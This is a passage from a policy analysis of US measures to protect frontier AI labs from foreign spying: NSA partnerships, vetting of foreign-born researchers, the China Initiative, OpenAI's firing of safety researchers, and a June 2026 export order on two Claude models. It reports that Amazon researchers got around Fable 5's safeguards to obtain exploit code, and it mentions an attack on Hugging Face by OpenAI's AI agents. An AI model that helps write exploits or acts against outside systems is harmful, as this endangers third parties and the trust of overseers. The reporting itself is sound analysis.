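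"Willing" means that a lab can decline help, and Section 4(c) doesn't require any company to meet a security standard or report a theft. A lab has reason to hesitate because the War Department is a customer that can punish it. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off an AI system that the armed forces rely on. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to relax limits on military uses of its models, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of that action, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for sharing threat intelligence, so a contract dispute doesn't have to stop warnings about spies.

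### What the Biden memorandum had asked for

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, President Biden's October 2024 memorandum (White House, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In NSM-25, Biden treated spying on AI companies as a problem for the intelligence agencies to investigate. He gave officials 90 days to recommend changes to the country's intelligence priorities that would help agencies better identify foreign intelligence threats to American AI. He gave them 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them.

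The first deadline in NSM-25 fell two days after Biden left office, so the memorandum had little time to work while he was president. Trump's memorandum offers companies more practical help, but its instruction on intelligence collection is mainly about foreign countries' own AI technology and how they use and govern it. The published text doesn't repeat Biden's order to look for foreign spying on the American industry, though the classified annex that was due by 3 September may.

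### What was in place by the deadline

The AI Security Center is older than the memorandum. It is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defence contractors and other companies. In April 2024, the AI Security Center published guidance on using AI systems securely. The NSA has since renamed it the Super Intelligence Security Center, adopting the administration's new term for AI. Its public page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, describes its mission as securing AI in national-security systems and among defence suppliers. The page promises partnerships with industry but names no partner.

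In August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that "a lot of conversations" were taking place with industry, especially frontier labs, but did not name the labs. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory on Chinese distillation, which gave every lab some threat intelligence whether or not it had a partnership.

The clearest statement came from the NSA on 8 December, two months after the deadline. The agency said it was working with the labs because foreign intelligence services were targeting "their models, research, and people", according to Lotz's *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (2026). The NSA did not name the labs or describe the help. It was also responding to reports that it had pressed labs to stop codebreaking research, so it had a reason to present the relationship as protective.

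Public evidence shows talks and some shared intelligence, but not joint break-in exercises, help with vetting or work on data centres. These may be happening in secret, since announcing them would reveal to foreign services which labs had improved and how. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the four officials met the deadline.

Labs also work with the Commerce Department, which NSPM-11 does not mention. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release and to research AI security. Most of this work concerns what a model can do, so a lab could pass every such test and still have weak security.

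Staff shortages may limit the help. CISA, the government's main civilian cyber defence agency, had lost about a third of its workforce in a year and was on its third acting director in June, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Trump nominated a permanent director in November.

### What Congress heard about counterintelligence

At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July, former officials said the government had not kept up with Chinese efforts to steal technology. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under President George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier labs as well as government agencies. H.R. McMaster, Trump's first-term national security adviser, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" because counterterrorism had drawn away people and money after 2001. Ben Buchanan,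 Biden's adviser on AI, said private companies had become targets and AI itself would change how agencies detect human spies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports no new cases or figures from the three.

Defense One also noted that Trump's recent orders on quantum computing had given the FBI and the intelligence agencies the job of protecting that research from foreign spies, while AI had no dedicated counterintelligence framework of this kind as of July. An agency with a standing duty can assign officers, ask for a budget and approach a company before anything has gone wrong. Under section 4(c), the government may never contact a company that doesn't want a partnership.

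David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, offered the same committee a more detailed plan in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. Feith argues that a company crosses a "counterintelligence threshold" when its technology becomes important enough for Chinese intelligence to want it. This can happen within months, for instance when a prototype works. The government often finds out only because the company wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in. Feith wants the intelligence agencies, working with the FBI and several departments, to lead a formal effort to spot such companies early and find out how China is trying to reach them.

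A company over the threshold would get a named counterintelligence contact, better threat intelligence, voluntary security assessments and advice on insiders and foreign investors. It would take on stricter duties only if it received classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access.

Frontier labs crossed any sensible threshold years ago. A threshold is more useful for the smaller companies around them, such as the data-labelling firms whose contractors got into Anthropic's unreleased model. Feith doesn't define the threshold precisely. One simple test would be whether a company's staff can access a frontier model before its release, which would cover many suppliers that have never dealt with an intelligence agency.

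Feith proposes a lasting security compact between the government and the labs. The government would provide classified intelligence, help with investigations and vetting, and respond quickly to incidents. In return, labs would meet "serious standards" for controlling powerful accounts, monitoring their systems, securing suppliers and handling breaches. This exchange is the main difference from section 4(c), which places no obligations on the labs. Feith leaves open who would write the standards and what would happen to a lab that failed them. The other recommendations cover military bases and the power grid, domestic manufacturing, and the chip controls that both Feith and Buchanan want to keep strict.

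### Voluntary or binding security

Any voluntary scheme has a serious weakness, because a spy who wants a frontier model can choose the easiest lab to rob. As an invented example, suppose five labs have models of similar quality. Four of them each have a 5 percent chance of losing their weights in a given year, and the fifth, which has refused all help, has a 40 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.6, or about 51 percent. Cutting the risk at each of the four willing labs to 1 percent would lower that chance only to 42 percent. Cutting the fifth lab's risk to 5 percent instead would lower it to 23 percent.

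Other industries have faced similar problems. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compared American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, the power grid, payment cards and government contractors. It also drew on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The study found that a set of rules needs four elements, and that each has failed somewhere.

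| Element | What it means | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | A body with legal authority, money and experts | Health-records investigators fell by 30 percent from 2010 to 2023 while breaches rose |
| Security requirements | Clear standards that keep up with threats | Officials left cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites unreviewed for more than a decade |
| Verification | Checks that companies do what they say | Defence contractors vouched for themselves, and audits in 2019 found basic protections missing |
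| Enforcement | Penalties, loss of benefits or bad publicity | Some electricity companies did not fully follow the industry's standards while they were voluntary |

The nuclear rules have the most force because nobody can run a plant without a licence. Operators must report events that might compromise security, and inspectors focus on plants with repeated or serious problems.

The chemical rules applied only to sites with set quantities of dangerous chemicals. The government gave these sites 18 goals, such as deterring theft and controlling access. Each site proposed its own way to meet them, and officials reviewed the plan. A university laboratory, for example, could put locks and guards on one building instead of fencing the whole campus. The law behind the rules expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them.

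The health rules cover more than a million organisations, many of them small. Officials gave them templates and interactive tools for assessing their own risks, which probably helped small practices more than fines would have. But officials relied heavily on self-assessment in the early years. When they began auditing a sample, they found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards.

There are only a few frontier labs, so the government could inspect all of them. The chemical approach suits them well because engineers still disagree about how to stop a leading state, and a rigid list of measures would soon be out of date. But inspectors would need to know how intelligence services attack, and most people who know this work for them.

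Mitch and colleagues rated four ways of governing AI security.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval required for sales to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

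NSPM-11's partnerships belong in the last row. Under the approach in the first row, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department with the power to inspect labs, have government hackers test them, fine them and suspend their operations. The ratings are informed judgements. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on breaches to determine which rules produced the best security, and they interviewed few current employees of AI labs.

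Supporters of voluntary help can point to a recent example. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI about their unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They did so without the threat of a fine, and the information stayed secret for months. Companies that expect penalties may report less. Binding rules also cost small companies more in proportion to their size, and a rule that slowed every American lab could help China.

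The same episode shows that the government has little power to compel labs. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and VandeHei couldn't establish whether all of them did. A lab can legally decline such a request or a partnership. Competition also discourages labs from adopting strict security voluntarily, as Nevo argued.

Binding rules for all labs would need a new law. The government's review of new models before release is voluntary because no statute yet allows a mandatory one, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse, as Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The government could act faster through its contracts. Agencies could refuse to buy models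 from a lab that fell short of a given security level, and most frontier labs want the government's business. This approach, shown in the table's second row, would miss any lab willing to give up federal sales.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The two-page document sets out four layers of control, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team should check that the controls work, and then an outside auditor should do the same. An independent committee of the board should receive the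 reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. The accord also says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

As Mascellino describes them, the accord's four layers address harm that a model might do, including breaking into other people's computers, but not theft of the model itself. An auditor could approve everything a lab does under the accord even if hundreds of employees had access to the lab's model weights.

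The standards that the companies have agreed to work on could close this gap fairly cheaply. The auditors will already be inside the companies and could also count the people with access to the weights, test the limit on outgoing data and report the results to the board. That would answer Anthropic's objection that the recent RAND assessment was done without seeing its internal systems. But a commercial auditor can confirm that a lab has the listed controls and probably can't say whether they would stop the Ministry of State Security.

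### The case against closer ties

The NSA wants to protect the labs, but it also wants "access to all the models", Kosiba said in August. Under an executive order of 2 June, the NSA's director decides which new models are powerful enough for the voluntary review, in which a lab gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The agency has been trying out Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to a New York Times report cited by Defense One.

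These roles can conflict, because a lab that shows the NSA its weak points to get help also shows them to an agency that tests and wants to use the lab's products. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". The order of 2 June expressly forbids compulsory licensing.

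The conflict is sharper in the dispute over encryption. The government is considering a rule that would give the NSA a first look at any significant codebreaking discovery made with AI, according to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An early look would help the agency protect American systems. It would also help the agency break foreign codes, and for that reason it might prefer that a weakness stay unfixed for a while.

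Some critics would therefore give the work to civilians. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to do so, said AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. OpenAI also wanted a civilian agency to evaluate models. But OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence and secure computing among the things that only the federal government can offer, and the NSA has much of both. The NSA could supply warnings and test defences while a civilian agency such as CAISI sets the standards and decides who has met them.

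Closer ties may also slow the labs down. During the 30-day review, labs must reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access in detail and limit their own employees' use of it. If the lab's researchers lost all access to the model for 30 days, the delay would equal about a seventh of American models' seven-month lead over Chinese ones. The actual delay should be shorter, because the limits are partial and work on the next model can continue. The NSA is also considering whether to require government clearances for sensitive codebreaking research, which could shut out many of the labs' foreign employees. The agency denies that it is slowing progress. It did not say whether it had asked labs to pause or narrow the research, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026).

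Civil-liberties groups object to the government's secrecy as well as its power. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Officials finished the rules for the model review in early August but did not publish them, according to the Center for American Progress (2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, lab employees can't know what the government may learn about them, and smaller companies can't tell whether the largest labs are getting favourable treatment.

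Congress may find it harder to learn about AI labs' partnerships with the NSA. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. The order appears in a list of recent legal alerts beside Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). A lab with a federal contract could therefore have to refuse a committee's questions about its NSA partnership. The law firm also wonders whether joining NSPM-11's planned reserve of outside AI experts will become an informal condition of doing business with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Joining the partnerships could become a condition in the same way, which would make labs' participation much less voluntary.

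The government might also fail to protect what the labs tell it. The thefts of hacking tools from the NSA and the CIA are reason enough to worry, and breaches have continued. In November 2026, Nextgov reported that someone had hacked an intelligence system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The system was unclassified, so the breach is weak evidence of how well the agencies protect their most secret files. But a government file describing the weaknesses of every frontier lab would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than a break-in at any one lab.

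Agencies can give much of the help in section 4(c) without creating such a file. The government sends labs warnings about hackers and suspicious job applicants. Government testers could leave their findings with the lab they tested and keep only a record of whether it had fixed the problems.

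## The China Initiative and the vetting of foreign-born researchers

Trump's June memorandum offers AI labs help with vetting their staff, many of whom come from China. The government previously looked for Chinese spies among researchers through the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. Prosecutors convicted some thieves and foreign agents, but they also charged professors over incomplete disclosure forms and frightened many scientists the country wanted to keep.

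### What prosecutors did

Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, announced the China Initiative in November 2018. It set new priorities for enforcing existing laws. According to a Department of Justice (2020) summary, prosecutors had to give trade-secret cases enough staff and finish them promptly. They also had to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", such as researchers in universities and laboratories whom China had drawn into passing on technology.

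The Justice Department never defined what made a case part of the Initiative, so counts differ. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, MIT Technology Review, 2021) counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that prosecutors later used against Linwei Ding. Another category, "research integrity", covered 23 cases, usually involving an allegation that an academic had hidden Chinese ties from a university or funding agency. Prosecutors had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants by then, partly because many of the others were in China.

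FBI Director Christopher Wray told Congress in April 2021 that the bureau had about 2,000 open economic-espionage cases leading back to the Chinese government. By September, prosecutors had charged 12 people at academic institutions and convicted four, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). The FBI's total also covered thefts from companies, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a success rate.

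Several academic cases then collapsed. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, because they could no longer prove them. A day later they agreed to dismiss 58 of the 59 counts against Simon Ang, formerly of the University of Arkansas, who pleaded guilty to one false statement to the FBI, according to Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022). That September a judge reversed three of the four convictions of Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer in Kansas, according to Robitzski's *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative*. An appeals court overturned the fourth in 2024.

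### The case against Anming Hu

Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen who taught at the University of Tennessee, was the first professor to go on trial under the Initiative, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The investigation began in March 2018, before Sessions' announcement, when an FBI agent looked Hu up on Google. The agent later admitted in court to using false information to put Hu on the no-fly list and to press him to spy for the United States, according to NextShark.

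FBI agents visited Hu in April 2018 to ask whether he belonged to a Chinese "talent program", which pays researchers abroad to bring their work to Chinese universities (Hao and Guo, 2021, *The FBI accused him of spying for China. It ruined his life*). He refused to become an informant. Agents watched him and his son, a student at the university, for about two years and found no evidence of spying.

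Prosecutors instead charged Hu with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements, The Intercept (2021) reports. A 2011 law bars NASA from paying for joint work with China or Chinese-owned companies, and Hu had a NASA grant. Prosecutors argued that he had hidden a job at Beijing University of Technology. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), a CV on his computer listed the job, but the CV he gave the University of Tennessee, his tenure application and his forms about outside interests did not.

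The jury couldn't agree on any count. In September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu of all six, finding that he had made no effort to hide his work in China and that there was "no evidence" he meant to deceive NASA, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. The omissions may have broken the university's rules, but they were not evidence that China had obtained any technology.

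### What its defenders say, and why it ended

The Justice Department's list of China Initiative cases includes serious ones. Xuehua Peng received four years in prison for collecting data cards at secret drop sites and taking them to China's Ministry of State Security. A scientist received two years for stealing information worth more than $1 billion from an American petroleum company. A judge convicted Hao Zhang of economic espionage in 2020, but prosecutors had charged him in 2015, before the Initiative began. In a review quoted by the USC U.S.-China Institute, the department said it had brought five economic-espionage cases since the launch.

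Defenders also note that about 80 percent of the department's economic-espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That share is a good reason to focus on China, though it partly reflects where prosecutors chose to look. Former officials told CBS News that they wanted to deter academics from concealing ties that China could exploit (CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*). The prosecutions may have done so, but nobody can count the thefts they prevented.

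Matthew Olsen, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the Initiative in February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, but that grouping the cases under China's name had created a "harmful perception" that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He feared this would alienate the communities that the Chinese government threatens, and noted that scientists had warned of a chilling effect on research. He also wanted a strategy that covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

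Olsen's division took over supervision of research cases. It would weigh a researcher's intent and the link to national security when deciding whether to prosecute, and researchers who voluntarily corrected their disclosures would be less likely to face charges. Prosecutors kept bringing theft and espionage cases involving China while dropping some of the more technical ones, according to the law firm Dechert's *A Year Later*. They charged Ding two years after the Initiative ended, so they evidently didn't need it to prosecute AI theft.

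### The effect on scientists

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 tenured and tenure-track scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, as the Initiative was ending. Of the respondents, 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and 61 percent had thought about leaving. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more.

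The survey probably overstates how common these fears were, because worried people had more reason to answer. It also took place during the pandemic and a wave of attacks on Asian Americans, so the Initiative can't explain all the anxiety. Fewer researchers probably left than considered it, because moving a family and a laboratory is hard.

The same researchers used the institutions listed on scientific papers to trace which scientists had moved. Departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, according to a Stanford summary of the data. But the data don't show why they left, and the rise began years before the Initiative, while Chinese universities were growing richer and recruiting hard.

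AI researchers may have been less willing to leave the United States than researchers in other fields. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. This result is reassuring about established researchers, but it leaves out students who decided not to come.

### Attempts to revive it

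In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with instructions to restore the Initiative's policies. Chu and Hirono, two members of Congress who opposed the plan, quote language directing the National Security Division to "reestablish an office" to counter Chinese espionage and influence in business and academia. *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) reports that Representative Tom Cole defended the provision as necessary to counter China.

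Lawmakers removed the language in January 2026 after civil-rights groups objected. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) credits the removal to a campaign by more than 1,000 professors, researchers and others. Congress had rejected similar language before, and supporters could try again in a later budget.

An office that pursued theft and recruitment by Chinese intelligence would be useful and could operate without reviving the prosecutions over grant forms. The weakest part of the supporters' case is their call to restore all the old policies.

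### How much U.S. labs depend on foreign researchers

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a CSET estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, which studied the authors of papers at major AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024. Of these authors, 38 percent had first degrees from China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

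Labs don't publish figures for their own staff, and people who write conference papers are an imperfect guide to who works at Anthropic or OpenAI. A degree from China also doesn't establish citizenship, because many of these researchers have since become Americans. Even so, the shares are large enough that a lab excluding everyone from China would probably lose some of its best people.

Just Security, citing The Information, reports that members of the administration suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of a June 2026 executive order.

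The best argument for treating Chinese citizens differently is that Beijing can threaten their relatives. Olsen described a case in which Chinese agents brought a target's elderly father to the United States to warn that the family would suffer if the target did not return to China. But most people whom Beijing could pressure this way are not spies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them Chinese citizens, and that Chinese intelligence has recruited two of the 300 and one of the other 700. Barring all 300 would remove two of the three spies, but also 298 loyal researchers, some of whom might then work for a Chinese competitor.

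### Vetting people by what they can reach

Just Security's proposal, published in July 2026, borrows from defence contractors and chipmakers, which have long employed foreign staff under the deemed-export rule. These companies use technology control plans, which set out in writing who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

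The proposal adapts screening and information security for AI labs. It would match the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access could cause, and consider contacts and conduct before nationality. U.S. arms-export rules offer a precedent by allowing some transfers to foreign employees if the company checks for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties.

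Labs would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. In most industries, a record of opened files is enough because controlled information is stored in files. An unreleased model, perhaps without the public version's safeguards, can generate such information on request without anyone opening a file.

Three invented employees show how the system might work.

Suppose an engineer from China maintains the billing system for models already on sale and can't open the weights or query unreleased models. The lab would check only the engineer's immigration status and whether the engineer is on a government list of restricted people. Most employees would need no further checks.

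A second employee, also a Chinese citizen, tests unreleased models for dangerous abilities. The lab reviews this tester's contacts and finds yearly visits to parents in Shanghai but no business there and no link to the Chinese state. It could reasonably allow the tester to work with most unreleased models and check the logs for questions unrelated to the job. Weapons tests are harder to allow, because a model's answer might count as military technical data, and the government's policy is to refuse arms-export licences for Chinese nationals. The lab would probably have to keep the tester off that work.

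The third is an American administrator who can copy raw weights between data centres. The administrator completes a detailed questionnaire, and the lab applies guidelines like those the government uses for security clearances, which cover foreign influence and financial trouble. The lab keeps checking after the first approval. If the administrator has large gambling debts and an undisclosed consulting contract abroad, the lab should remove their access, even though a nationality check would have found nothing wrong.

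Grading the checks also saves time. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, and the three levels of vetting take one hour, 20 hours and 200 hours per person. If 1,800 people need the lightest check, 180 the middle one and 20 the deepest, vetting them all would take 9,400 hours. Giving everyone the deepest check would take 400,000 hours.

A review of contacts might well have caught Ding, who spent months in China and was raising money for a company there. But Just Security's examples of sensitive access mainly involve models and weights, while Ding took design documents. A lab that used only those examples to decide how closely to vet its staff could give an engineer like him the lightest check. To avoid that, it would need to count its most important algorithmic secrets as sensitive too.

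Vetting people by their foreign contacts can also become a way of vetting them by nationality. Almost anyone who grew up in China has relatives there, and calling them counts as continuing contact with Chinese citizens. Reviewers have to distinguish a family visit from a hidden job. Employees would be more likely to report both if they could correct omissions without punishment, as Olsen's policy allowed grant applicants to do.

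Nationality would still matter for some work. Exceptions let companies release certain controlled technology to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. A lab must apply for a separate licence for each one and keep that employee away from the controlled work while officials decide.

### California's law on investigative reports

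Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background investigations. To use an outside firm's investigative report in a decision about someone's job, an employer must disclose in writing what the inquiry covers and get the person's written permission. The person also has a right to request a copy of the report.

These rules protect people from losing jobs over false reports, but they can defeat a counterintelligence inquiry. Showing a job applicant a report that they have been meeting a Chinese intelligence officer would warn the applicant, and perhaps the officer, that someone had noticed. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that such an assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

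Just Security suggests two ways to address the problem. Under the federal partnerships, the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Or Congress could override the conflicting state procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs, leaving the law's other protections in place.

Either change could leave employees unable to answer a false accusation. The FBI, for example, put Hu on the no-fly list based on false information. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could examine the evidence on the employee's behalf. The lab could also have an unfavourable recommendation affect only the person's access, so that the person loses a particular assignment but keeps the job.

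### OpenAI's dismissals and outside evaluators

Rules on sensitive information also govern what employees may tell the outside organisations that check a lab's safety. In October 2026, a public dispute began over OpenAI's use of such rules after it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI had let Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact.

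*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It alleged a pattern of violations but did not publish the details or link the firings to METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said each researcher had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

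The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. In their letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Balesni discussed this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

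OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information for an article about OpenAI's Astra model.

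Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what leaves the company, since an evaluator's files may describe weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could use. It might also be unable to prove its case publicly without revealing more. But the researchers say the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written while they worked on it, and OpenAI has not shown which rule each of them broke.

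The uncertainty may weaken security. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to share could withhold facts that an evaluator needs. If Wang's account is accurate, they may also hesitate to report their own mistakes, which a lab needs to hear about quickly. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings to reduce METR's role. The company says it remains committed to outside evaluators, and an internal memo "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

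The clear written procedures that the letter recommends would help. They could name who may speak to an evaluator, list what needs approval and require the company to give written reasons when it accuses someone of a breach. Evaluators need rules too. In September Sam Altman promised them ongoing access like an employee's, so a foreign intelligence service would have the same reason to recruit some of them as to recruit the lab's own staff. The lab could vet each evaluator according to their level of access.

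## The June 2026 order on two Claude models, and whether protection can replace export controls

In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign persons anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the company's best models unless they had a licence. The restriction lasted two weeks and was far harsher than vetting employees by what they can access. It restarted an argument about whether the United States should deny its technology to others at all, or focus on guarding it.

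### What the order required

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations that defend computer systems could use it.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their findings and acted within three days of the release, although a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested and approved Fable 5 beforehand.

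On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a licence. The letter covered any export of the two models and any access to them by a foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters, usually about particular customers in China.

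Lutnick's stated reason for the order was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking it.

A nationality rule for an online service is hard to enforce without turning the service off. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Even a working check would have let some foreign users through. Chinese companies had already used tens of thousands of false accounts to distil Claude, and a military intelligence service could hide its identity at least as well.

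### Eighteen days without the models

Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the flaws minor and already known, and argued that applying the same standard to every lab would "essentially halt all new model deployments". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

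Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the order didn't deny Chinese intelligence any capability that the Amazon report had revealed. But Anthropic was testing a claim in its own defence, and the government may have worried less about these flaws than about what a better bypass would unlock. Officials didn't publish their evaluation.

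In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore use Mythos 5 without a licence but not Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had more safeguards.

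Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, writing that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

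Neither the order nor the filter made the weights harder to steal. Both concerned what people could do with a model under Anthropic's control, and a thief with the weights could run the model without the filter.

The department continued to threaten restrictions. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said companies now knew that it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary review, S&P Global (2026) reports. A government request could also limit a release, much as a letter could. On 26 June another developer, evidently OpenAI, announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

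### Whether using a model is an export

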